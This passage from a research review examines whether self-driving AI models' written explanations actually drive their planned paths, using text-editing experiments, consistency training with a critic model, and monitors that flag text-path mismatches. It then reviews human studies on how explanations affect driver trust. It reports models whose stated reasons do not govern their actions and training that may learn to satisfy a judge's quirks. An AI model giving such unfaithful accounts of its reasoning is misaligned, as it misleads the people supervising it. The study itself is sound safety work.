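The rate at which the path changed when the object disappeared would be more informative, but Manalu and colleagues do not give one. They inspected the paths and found that some did not follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 originally planned to nudge right around a truck. With the truck removed, its text described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. The truck was probably not the reason for the original path, although the first explanation had named it.

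### Is the end of the path a fair test?

In a simpler test, Manalu and colleagues took the unedited runs in which a model's text specified a move left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases (93%). The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, with matches in 71 of 155 cases (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo 1.

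Alpamayo often describes a brief nudge within its lane rather than a turn, so this is not necessarily alarming. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the model planned to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The road bent to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. Relative to the lane, however, the car moved 1.5 metres left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. A test based only on the endpoint would count this as a contradiction.

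If bends in the road always determined which side the path ended on, even a perfectly faithful model would match its text only about half the time, since roads bend left about as often as right. The car may also finish a nudge and return to the middle of its lane before the path ends. The endpoint is therefore a poor test of a nudge, though it is a fair test of a turn at a junction. Manalu and colleagues don't report how many of the 155 cases were nudges. Yu and colleagues judged whole paths with the road in view and found that 74 of 100 carried out the stated manoeuvre. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues included decisions about speed and left out unreliable explanations.

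There is a different reason to be cautious about AutoVLA's 93%. The model receives a driving instruction along with its images, and an instruction to turn left could shape the text and the path separately. The two would then agree even if neither affected the other. Rewriting AutoVLA's decisions had a small effect, which suggests that something like this happens.

### Why studies of the same model disagree

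Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strong, but Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found none in the scene they tested.

On an empty simulated road, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one that called for a stop because a stationary car was blocking the lane. This shortened the distance the model planned to travel in the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. When they fed it the same false text at every step of a drive, the car covered 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Text that called for acceleration lengthened the planned distance by 0.08 metres.

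Chembu and colleagues used a real scene in which the car accelerated straight through a green light. They replaced the explanation with five others, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text controlled the path, the five paths should have diverged. Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed close together, and the researchers concluded that its reasoning was decorative.

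| | Manalu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 real events in the model's usual format | Two empty simulated roads, some runs with obstacles added | One real junction from a public dataset |
| Edits | Decision rewritten, negated or taken from another scene | Stop for a pedestrian or car, or accelerate | Five different manoeuvres |
| Does the car move along the edited path? | No | No in some tests, yes in others | No |
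| Measure | Average distance between paths, less the effect of a paraphrase | Planned distance, distance travelled and crashes | Whether plotted paths visibly spread out |
| Result for Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.48 to 0.64 metres | 0.39 metres less in one plan, 20 metres less in a drive | No visible effect |

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured the effect. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, so a shift of 0.39 metres would be hard to see on a plot of its path. All three studies are consistent with a single false sentence having only a small effect on a single plan. The large effect appears in closed-loop testing, where the car carries out each plan and makes the next one from its new position and speed. A slightly shorter plan leaves the car slightly slower, the next plan starts from that lower speed, and the false text shortens it again.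 Open-loop tests examine one plan at a time, so they cannot show this build-up. Repeating a false sentence at every step is a severe test, though, because a model's own mistake might last only a moment.

The images probably matter as well, because Alpamayo learned from real video and CARLA's computer graphics are unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this weakens its vision and gives the text more influence, so they describe their effect sizes as upper bounds. They also found that the text's influence depended on how conspicuous a hazard was. They put a pedestrian near the kerb and told the model at every step that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without the false text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the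 false text had no effect.

But this does not explain why the five paths still did not diverge when Chembu and colleagues also hid the images and the record of the car's motion, leaving the explanation as the only remaining input they tested. If the images had been overriding the text, hiding them should have given the text more influence. The edited text may never have reached the part of the model that produces the path. Nguyen and colleagues ruled out this kind of error in their own experiment by putting the model's original text back through their editing software and confirming that the internal data and the path were identical. Chembu and colleagues describe no similar check on their single scene.

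The results of Manalu and colleagues deserve the most weight for ordinary driving because the team used many real scenes in the format the model was built for and allowed for changes in wording. Their results suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's text has a real but modest influence on its path. Nguyen and colleagues add that a modest influence can be dangerous if the text stays wrong and the hazard is hard to see. A stronger link between text and action would not necessarily make the car safer, since a third of the explanations that Yu and colleagues checked were unreliable.

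Both Manalu's group and Nguyen's found a weaker effect in Alpamayo 1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpamayo 1.5's reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but they also say the newer model has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

None of the three studies separates the stated reason from the decision. "Stop for the pedestrian" and "Stop for the car" had nearly the same effect on Alpamayo 1.5, shortening its plan by 0.35 and 0.39 metres. The model may have responded only to the word "stop". An assessor could check this by changing the cause while keeping the decision, for example from a junction 30 metres ahead to a cyclist 10 metres ahead. If the car still planned to stop in the same place, the stated cause would have had no influence on the plan.

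### What a strict definition of faithfulness requires

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define faithfulness by what happens when someone edits the text. Their model writes its reasoning in three steps: a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre. In general, call the steps $z_1$ to $z_K$, the observations $o$ and the path $a$. If an experimenter replaces step $k$ with $z'_k$, a faithful model must satisfy

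$$p\big(a \mid do(z_k = z'_k),\, o,\, z_{<k}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}}\big[p(a \mid z_K)\big].$$

Here $do(z_k = z'_k)$ means that the experimenter sets the step instead of letting the model write it, and $z_{<k}$ stands for the earlier steps. On the right-hand side, the model writes the remaining steps from the replacement, and the path depends only on the last step. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right regardless of what the images show.

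Alpamayo cannot meet this standard because the component that produces its path also receives information from the images. Probably no car should meet it in full. "Turn right" does not specify the curve of the road or the position of the kerb, so a car that followed only those words could not steer safely. A more practical standard would require the text to determine the manoeuvre and allow the images to determine the exact path. Even that is stricter than an accurate report requires, because the text could be accurate without controlling anything, as a speedometer is.

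Running such experiments throughout training is usually impractical, so Foutter and colleagues use consistency as a substitute. They count an explanation as consistent only if the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification.

They prove that a faithful model would always pass if the judge were perfect, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness as they define it. It is not sufficient, because a model could choose its path directly from the images and also write a sensible account that happened to fit. In the junction example, "Stop for the red light ahead" could pass every check even if the car had stopped only for the cyclist.

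The proof assumes that each step follows from the meaning of the one before. A badly trained model might turn left whenever its text read "turn right". The text would completely control the path, but every explanation would fail the check. So a mismatch shows that an explanation is misleading, but the text may still have influenced the path.

Reasoning can also improve driving without being faithful. Foutter and colleagues call this functional reasoning. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA found that Alpamayo 1's average error was 11.8% lower when it wrote its explanation than when they limited the explanation to a single token. Some of that gain may again come from the extra computation. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often produced a better path even when its explanation was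 no better or did not fit the scene.

### Training a model to be consistent

To train for consistency, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller model that judges each of the five checks. Its accuracy averaged 87%, with consistent and inconsistent examples weighted equally. They then trained a driving model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for staying close to a human driver's path and for consistency, as judged by the critic. The training drives came from the United States, and the results below come from about 20,000 drives in Germany.

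| Training | Explanations that passed all five checks | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Rewards for accurate paths and for satisfying Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Compared with rewarding accurate paths alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but made the paths about 4% less accurate. Its consistency gain over rewarding expert-like reasoning was only about 4 points, and nearly four in ten explanations still failed at least one check.

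Google's Gemini model labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from and also judged the final results. In a trial with 100 explanations, Gemini's verdicts matched those of most human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, which gives some reason to trust them. But the driving model may have learned partly to match quirks in Gemini's judgments. Foutter and colleagues showed that the explanations became more consistent, but not that they became more faithful, because they did not report whether editing the trained model's text changed its path any more than before.

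They also tested whether consistency helped in emergencies by adding hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to images of 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio produced both suitable text and a suitable path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five successes instead of three, so the 1.6-fold improvement that Foutter and colleagues report could easily be chance. Both rates are also far too low to rely on in a car.

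### Using a mismatch as a warning

Detecting a mismatch between text and path could still be useful while the car is driving, even if nobody knows whether the text influenced the path. If the model writes that it will yield and then plans to accelerate, at least one of its outputs is probably wrong. Yu and colleagues built three monitors for such cases. The simplest translates set phrases and movements into labels and checks whether the labels match, much as NVIDIA did when it rewarded agreement in training. The other two use a language model to judge whether the text and path agree. One gives it only the car's planned positions and speeds, and the other also includes the car's position relative to the lane.

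The table shows their results on the 100 reliable explanations, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. People had labelled 26 of the paths as mismatches and 9 as unsafe.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms on matching paths (of 74) | Unsafe paths caught (of 9) | Alarms on safe paths (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrases and labels | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Judge with positions only | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
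| Judge with lane information | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |

Information about where the lane goes makes a large difference, for the same reason that the endpoint is a poor test of a nudge. The best monitor caught 81% of mismatches and raised false alarms on 5% of matching paths. With other judges, the lane-aware monitor caught a similar number but raised between 7 and 22 false alarms.

Paths that did not match their explanations were also more often unsafe (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). The best monitor caught all seven unsafe mismatched paths. A conventional monitor, which watched for other road users within two seconds' reach, caught only four of the nine unsafe paths overall and raised 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues also picked 15 more unsafe paths from unusually hazardous scenes, and the best monitor raised an alarm for 7 of them. Five of the 15 matched their explanations, so even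 a perfect mismatch detector would have missed them.

Such a monitor still raises too many false alarms for a car to brake at every one. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of one false alarm every two seconds. Unsafe plans are also much rarer in ordinary driving than the 9% in this test. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor kept the same rates, only about one alarm in 250 would concern an unsafe plan. The real rates might be worse, because people had already removed the unreliable explanations from the test, and nobody would do that in a moving car. The monitor would be more useful for choosing which recorded drives an engineer should review.

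An explanation that changes when the input is slightly altered might be another warning sign. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog and changes of brightness to images from 1,996 drives and ran Alpamayo 1 on both versions. Its path changed by an average of 4.1 metres when its explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when the explanation changed. These figures combine the differences at all 64 points on the path, and correspond to roughly 0.5 and 2.7 metres at a typical point.

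This does not show that the new explanation caused the new path, since the fog could have changed both. A changed explanation could still serve as a warning without causing the change in path, and the association between the two was fairly strong. But it would produce many needless alarms, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted even a one-word change. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but increased the average distance from the human driver's path by only 0.05 metres. A car in real fog also has no clear image of the same moment for comparison. Engineers would need a substitute, such as the explanation from a moment earlier, but that might differ only because the traffic had changed.

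### A test sequence for an assessor

An assessor with access to the model and its recorded drives could combine these methods in the following order.

1. **Find out when the model writes its text and whether the text can affect the path.** If it cannot, the assessor may at most call the text an accurate commentary. She can skip the text edits in steps 2 and 5 but should still change the images.
2. **Check the editing software.** Putting the model's own text back should leave the path unchanged, and putting in different text should change the data that reaches the path-producing component. If either check fails, the later text edits permit no conclusion.
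3. **Compare the text with the scene.** She should report each kind of claim separately, because a model may be good at describing the car ahead and bad at describing gaps in traffic. A good result permits her to say that the descriptions are usually accurate.
4. **Compare the text with the path.** She should measure sideways movement relative to the lane and include the whole path. A good result permits her to say that the car usually does what it states, but not why.
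5. **Edit the text and hold the images fixed.** She should try a paraphrase, nonsense, a different decision, and the same decision with a different cause. If the path moves as the new decision requires, and by more than it does for a paraphrase, the stated decision influences the car. If only the cause has changed and the path adapts to it, the stated cause influences the car too. If nonsense has as much effect as a new decision, there is no evidence that the meaning matters. If nothing moves the path, she may say that the text had no detectable effect in those scenes.
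6. **Edit the images and let the model write new text.** Removing the named cause should change the path, and removing something irrelevant should not. This result permits her to say that the car was responding to the thing it named, even if the text had no influence in step 5.
7. **Repeat the important cases in a closed-loop simulation.** She should include hazards that are hard to see. If false text makes the car hit them, the text has real influence, and the builder must prevent the model's mistakes from reaching the controls.

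At the junction with the red light and the cyclist, step 6 takes several runs. Suppose the assessor turns the light green and the car still stops. The light may still have mattered, because the cyclist alone may have been enough to stop the car. She restores the red light and removes the cyclist, and the car stops again. She then turns the light green with the cyclist gone, and the car drives on. These runs show that the red light was a sufficient reason to stop but not the only one, so the car's explanation was true but incomplete.

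## Testing whether explanations help people judge a self-driving car

An explanation is useful to a supervising driver if it helps her calibrate her trust, so that she leaves the car alone when it is driving well and steps in when it is not. Assessors can run software to check whether an explanation is faithful, such as whether the car really did stop for the red light it named, but they have to test people to find out whether hearing about the light helped the driver.

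### What to measure

In most experiments, researchers ask people how much they trust the car, often on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings are easy to collect, but researchers also need other measures.

| Measure | How to take it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | Questionnaire after a drive | Whether the trust is deserved |
| Reliance when the car is right | Share of good decisions that the person leaves alone | How she treats bad decisions |
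| Reliance when the car is wrong | Share of bad decisions that she leaves alone | How she treats good decisions |
| Prediction | Pause the drive and ask what the car will do next | Whether she would act in time |
| Workload | Questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration | Whether the effort improved safety |
| Takeover performance | Time taken to regain control, and how safely she then drives | Anyone riding in a car with no controls |

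Reliance can be measured on a scale rather than as a yes or no. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues showed 206 licensed drivers computer-generated pictures of two journeys in an automated car. In one journey, the car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school appears from behind some trees. At each scene, the drivers chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking over the controls. The researchers converted each choice into the level of autonomy, from 0 to 3, that the driver was granting the car.

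Some drivers saw a minimal display and others saw everything the car was processing. The amount of information, the scenario and the drivers' demographics all affected their choices. But the drivers were choosing answers beside a still picture, at no risk, and might act differently at 70 mph.

### An example with 100 decisions

Suppose an automated car makes 100 decisions under a driver's supervision, and 80 are right. The driver can accept each decision or reject it by taking over. Without explanations, the driver accepts 60 of the right decisions and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the driver accepts 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that accepting a wrong decision does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

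| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Correct responses | 60 + 10 rejected = 70 | 76 + 2 rejected = 78 |
| Total cost | 20 × 1 + 10 × 5 = 70 | 4 × 1 + 18 × 5 = 94 |

The drivers with explanations accept more of the car's decisions, respond correctly more often, and would probably report more trust in the car. But the total cost has risen by about a third, because they now accept almost every decision. Rejecting all 100 decisions would bring the total down to 80. A researcher who collected only trust ratings, or counted only correct responses, would miss this and call the explanations a success.

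The explanations also made the drivers worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accepted 75% of right decisions and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. With explanations, they accepted 95% and 90%, a gap of 5 points.

Whether this is a bad bargain depends on the cost of a mistake and on how often the car makes one. Let $e$ be the share of decisions that are wrong and $k$ the cost of accepting a wrong decision, compared with 1 for rejecting a right one. The explanations raise acceptance of right decisions by 20 points and of wrong ones by 40, so they reduce the total cost only if

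$$0.20\,(1-e) > 0.40\,ke, \quad \text{which means} \quad k < \frac{1-e}{2e}.$$

With one decision in five wrong, the limit is 2, so the explanations do harm at a cost ratio of 5. If only one decision in 1,000 were wrong and drivers responded at the same rates, the limit would be about 500. The same explanations could therefore be harmful in a prototype and useful in a mature car. However, a fatal crash could easily be worse than 500 unnecessary takeovers.

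### Evidence from other AI systems

The largest body of evidence concerns rated trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combines the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 studies from three databases and left out those that did not report the statistics they needed. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (also reported as 0.194), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

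Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in their summary, but it is weak by the scale they use in their results. The studies' findings also varied widely, and Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the size of those differences suggests that the true correlation in most settings would lie between about 0 and 0.4, so explanations may have almost nothing to do with trust in some settings.

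The average also doesn't measure whether the trust was deserved. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. People who already like a system might also rate it highly for both clarity and trustworthiness, which would produce a correlation even if explanations had no effect.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments to examine how well people chose between answers, some with help from an AI system. He measured effects by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals' scores vary.

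| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer and very little from the explanation. An effect of 0.09 means that a typical person with explanations would outperform about 54% of people who had only the AI's answers. The effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could easily be due to chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

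All of these were classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to supervising a car. Haag also scored people by the share of decisions they got right. Because that score counts every error equally, it would rise for the drivers in the 100-decision example.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found much the same pattern as in the example when people worked on several tasks with an AI system about as accurate as they were. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they report that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not these were correct, and did not improve the combined performance of person and AI.

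### Empty and wrong explanations

An explanation may raise trust even if it contains no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Some users of a nutrition recommender received real explanations, some received none, and some received sentences that sounded like reasons but conveyed nothing. Users trusted the system about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. In a car, an empty explanation might be "Braking because the driving system has selected a lower speed". The study was small and nobody's safety was at stake, but its result is a good reason to include an empty explanation as a control in any experiment on trust, to test whether the content of the real explanation affects trust.

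People may also believe false explanations. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to overlook errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. Cabitza's group attributed this to a halo effect, in which people assume a system is correct without checking.

Atf and Lewis cite another apparent case as a warning about over-reliance. In a study by Ayoub and colleagues, explanations raised trust in a model's predictions more for false claims than for true ones. But a model can correctly predict that a claim is false, and the added trust would then be deserved.

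Kaufman and colleagues then tested wrong explanations in driving and found that they reduced trust. In their online experiment, 232 people watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds. Every participant saw nine scenes in three versions. The car drove identically and correctly in all three, but its explanation, shown on the dashboard and spoken aloud, differed. For example, when the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The worst version also gave the wrong action, merging right instead of braking.

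| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell, since the driving had not changed. The response seems reasonable, because a passenger who hears about a cyclist and sees a pedestrian cannot tell whether the mistake is only in the explanation or also in the software that steers the car. Confidence fell by almost another half point when the worst version described an action that would have caused an accident had the car taken it.

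These participants could catch the errors because they were watching the road and knew something about driving. They also saw three versions of each scene, which made the errors easier to notice. A passenger who is reading could not check the explanations this way and might believe a wrong one, as Cabitza's participants did. The sample was also young (average age 23.6) and about three-quarters female. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports the same experiment, so it is not a second confirmation.

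The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it shows that accurate explanations are better than wrong ones, but not that they are better than no explanation. The middle column shows that a wrong reason led to worse results even when the car described its action correctly, so a car should not guess at a reason just to complete a sentence. This advice rests on one experiment, and leaving out the reason also has a drawback.

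### How much to say

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested what happens when a car states its action without a reason. In a driving simulator with automatic braking, they varied the message that drivers heard just before the car acted. A "how" message described the action, such as "The car is braking," and a "why" message gave the cause, such as "Obstacle ahead."

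Drivers who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. They preferred "why" messages and drove better with them. They drove most safely when they heard both, but the longer messages also increased their negative feelings. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore choose "why" messages alone and miss the safest option.

"How" messages may do badly in part because they tell the driver little that she cannot already feel, and she still has to find out why the car is braking. This is at most part of the reason, since adding "how" to "why" made driving safer. These drivers were still partly in control of the car. A robotaxi passenger has no use for information that would help her drive, so the case for giving her both "how" and "why" is weaker.

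In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of information much more. Thirty-five people, 12 of them with visual impairments, took part in an online video study of rides in a fully automated car. At the lowest level, the car conveyed only safety-relevant information. The middle level added what the car was doing and how the journey was progressing, for example that a road closure would delay arrival by a minute. The highest level added descriptions of passing sights and the destination.

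Trust and user experience improved with more information, but the benefit appeared to level off at the middle amount, which participants with visual impairments often preferred. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its type, because each level included everything in the one below. For example, people might have liked a short ride description that included the sights but left out the road closures. The lowest level also gave little information, so the results do not mean that a car that already provides a lot should provide more.

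Speech is essential for a passenger who cannot see a dashboard, and passengers don't have to learn a code to understand it, as they would with a vibrating seat. But it passes quickly and competes with conversation. Colley and colleagues cite research by Glatz and colleagues, who found that speech worked better for urgent information and that recognisable sounds were especially effective for information about context. They also cite Nadri and colleagues, who found that sound and visuals together made people more aware of their surroundings than visuals alone.

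A display can also help without explaining why the car behaves as it does. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers out in real vehicles and used mixed reality to show them what the car had detected. Passengers could check, for example, that the car had detected a cyclist they could see. The display improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding to mental effort.

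Together, these experiments favour briefly stating the cause of the car's action. A driver who may need to act should also be told what the car is doing, though only Koo and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. The advice to limit explanations to the car's actions and the progress of the journey rests on Colley and colleagues alone. Theirs is also the only evidence here on what passengers with visual impairments need, and 12 people are too few to settle that question.

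### When to speak

Hearing "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." before the car stops gives a passenger time to prepare instead of being startled. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this timing matters with 32 people in a driving simulator. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. The car gave no explanations on one drive. On the other three, it explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, explained them within a second afterward, or announced its planned action and asked permission.

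Participants rated their trust highest when the car explained itself before acting. When Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for explanations before and after the action, they found no significant difference from the ratings when the car gave no explanation. Neither anxiety nor workload differed significantly between the four drives. The trust ratings help explain earlier results that Du and colleagues review. Forster's group found that spoken explanations before an action raised trust. Körber's group found no significant gain in trust from explanations given after the car had asked the driver to take over, although participants felt they understood the system better.

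Asking permission brought little benefit. Participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent, and they gave it lower trust ratings than the car that explained itself in advance. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed these two about equally. People's own idea of trust may therefore differ from what the questionnaire measured.

The comparison may be flawed because, according to the published list, each type of drive had its own three events. For example, the car that explained itself in advance slowed for an oversized vehicle, while the one that explained itself afterwards changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may have come from the events. This is less worrying because the results agree with Forster's and Körber's, but their experiments differed in other ways too.

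The evidence is good enough to recommend that a car explain planned manoeuvres, such as a change of route, before it makes them, but it cannot do this in an emergency. At 30 mph, a car covers about 94 metres in seven seconds, and the Uber car in Tempe did not detect the woman that early. When a car has to brake suddenly, it should act first and explain afterwards, since the explanation may improve the passenger's understanding even if it does not raise trust. The advice against asking permission merely to gain trust rests on a single study.

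### When silence is better

Passengers would soon tire of a car that explained every event in advance. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) compared a car that spoke immediately at every event with one that sometimes waited 20 seconds or stayed silent. The 41 participants each tried both versions, wearing a headset that placed them in a virtual passenger seat. They watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone.

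The researchers decided in advance how the selective car would treat each event. The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The first number in each pair is for the car that always spoke, and the second is for the selective car.

| Event and passenger's activity | Selective car | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 4.66, 4.46 | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
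| Work zone, watching the road | Silent | 4.37, 4.61 | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle, counting task | Speaks at once | 6.05, 6.07 | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, counting task | Waits | 4.17, 5.20 | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point, video | Waits | 4.05, 5.00 | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown, video | Silent | 3.68, 5.20 | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

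Participants found the delayed messages less interrupting, more appropriate and not significantly less useful. Giving no message was clearly better for a mild slowdown during a video.

The results for pedestrians suggest that a spoken message can be useful even when it describes something the passenger can see. Participants rated silence as less interrupting than speech but no more appropriate, and only about half as useful. Some wanted evidence that the car had detected what they had seen. One valued the message about the emergency vehicle because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too." The display that Kim and colleagues tested on real roads suggests that a brief sound or an outline on a screen might provide the same reassurance with less interruption, but Hamid and colleagues did not test these.

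Small differences in the table should be interpreted with caution. The two cars treated the emergency vehicle identically, with the same recording at the same moment, yet participants rated one car 0.56 points more interrupting. Their opinion of each event probably depended partly on the rest of the ride.

Average trust in the communication was almost identical, at 4.95 for the car that always spoke and 4.96 for the selective car. But people who already trusted automated vehicles tended to trust the selective car's communication more, while sceptics tended to prefer the car that always spoke. The correlation between initial trust and preference for the selective car's communication was 0.72.

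If passengers could choose how much the car says, the people who trust it most would hear the least, including some who trust it too much. The car could follow their choice for routine events but still speak when something important has gone wrong. That exception is a judgement about safety rather than a finding, and the rules for delay and silence are based on this one study of people aged 19 to 30.

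### How to convey uncertainty

A car that always sounds confident does not help its driver spot the 20 wrong decisions in the earlier example. Suppose it instead shows a warning whenever its confidence is low, which happens for 12 of the wrong decisions and 8 of the right ones. If the driver rejects the 20 decisions with warnings and accepts the other 80, she responds correctly 84 times. The total penalty is 8 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48, compared with 70 without any help and 94 with the explanations.

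Two simulator experiments support this approach. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation then failed, those drivers had a larger margin before a collision. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) gave drivers a continuous display of how well the car could cope with snow. They report that these drivers took control faster when needed, although they had spent less time looking at the road.

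Showing drivers the car's uncertainty increased their trust in Beller's experiment and reduced it in Helldin's. Du and colleagues cite both experiments as showing that the displays increased trust, which is not true of Helldin's. This difference matters less than it seems, because in both experiments the displays helped drivers respond better when the car could not handle the situation. Lower trust may be appropriate if a car has trouble driving in snow.

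Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in a model's predictions, but explanations of individual predictions had no clear effect on this. The scores alone did not improve people's final decisions, perhaps because a person who knows that a model is unsure still needs to know the right answer herself, which is easier for a driver who can see the road.

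A builder can reasonably show the car's uncertainty to a driver who may have to take over, since more than one experiment supports doing so. The display has to be accurate, so when the car reports 90% confidence, the situation should turn out well about nine times in ten. Neither driving experiment tested spoken doubts such as "I'm not sure whether the road is clear", and there is little reason to voice them to a passenger who can't act on them.

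### Testing with a car that makes mistakes

In the experiments by Du et al., Kaufman et al. and Hamid et al., the car handled every event properly, so higher trust was harmless and the researchers could not learn whether people would have kept trusting a car that drove badly. Most of the evidence also comes from people who were in no danger.

| Experiment | People | Setting | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
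| Koo and colleagues | Drivers | Simulator with automatic braking | Attitudes and safety of driving |
| Du and colleagues | 32 | Simulator, no takeovers | Trust, preference, anxiety and workload |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 | Online videos of simulated drives | Comfort, stated reliance, satisfaction and confidence |
| Tanevska and colleagues | 206 | Online still pictures | Stated actions, comfort and trust |
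| Colley and colleagues | 35 | Online video | Trust, perceived safety, awareness and mental effort |
| Hamid and colleagues | 41 | Virtual reality | Appropriateness, interruption, trust and usefulness |
| Kim and colleagues | Passengers | Real vehicles with mixed reality | Trust, perceived safety, awareness and mental effort |

Researchers cannot ethically let a real car make dangerous mistakes with an unsuspecting passenger, so they must stage the mistakes in a simulator. But if one decision in five is wrong, as in the example, participants will soon learn to watch closely, while a person whose car has driven well for six months may not be watching at all.

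One remedy is to let each participant ride for a long time without incident and then stage a single mistake, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist. The researcher counts how many people intervene, with and without explanations. Each person supplies only one useful observation, so the experiment has to be large. A researcher would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who accept the mistake. That is roughly twelve times as many as Du and colleagues tested in total. Seventeen in each group would be enough for a rise from 50% to 90%, as in the example. A small experiment could therefore rule out a disastrous effect on reliance, but not a smaller effect that would still matter across a fleet.

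## Testing whether explanations help operators supervise military robots

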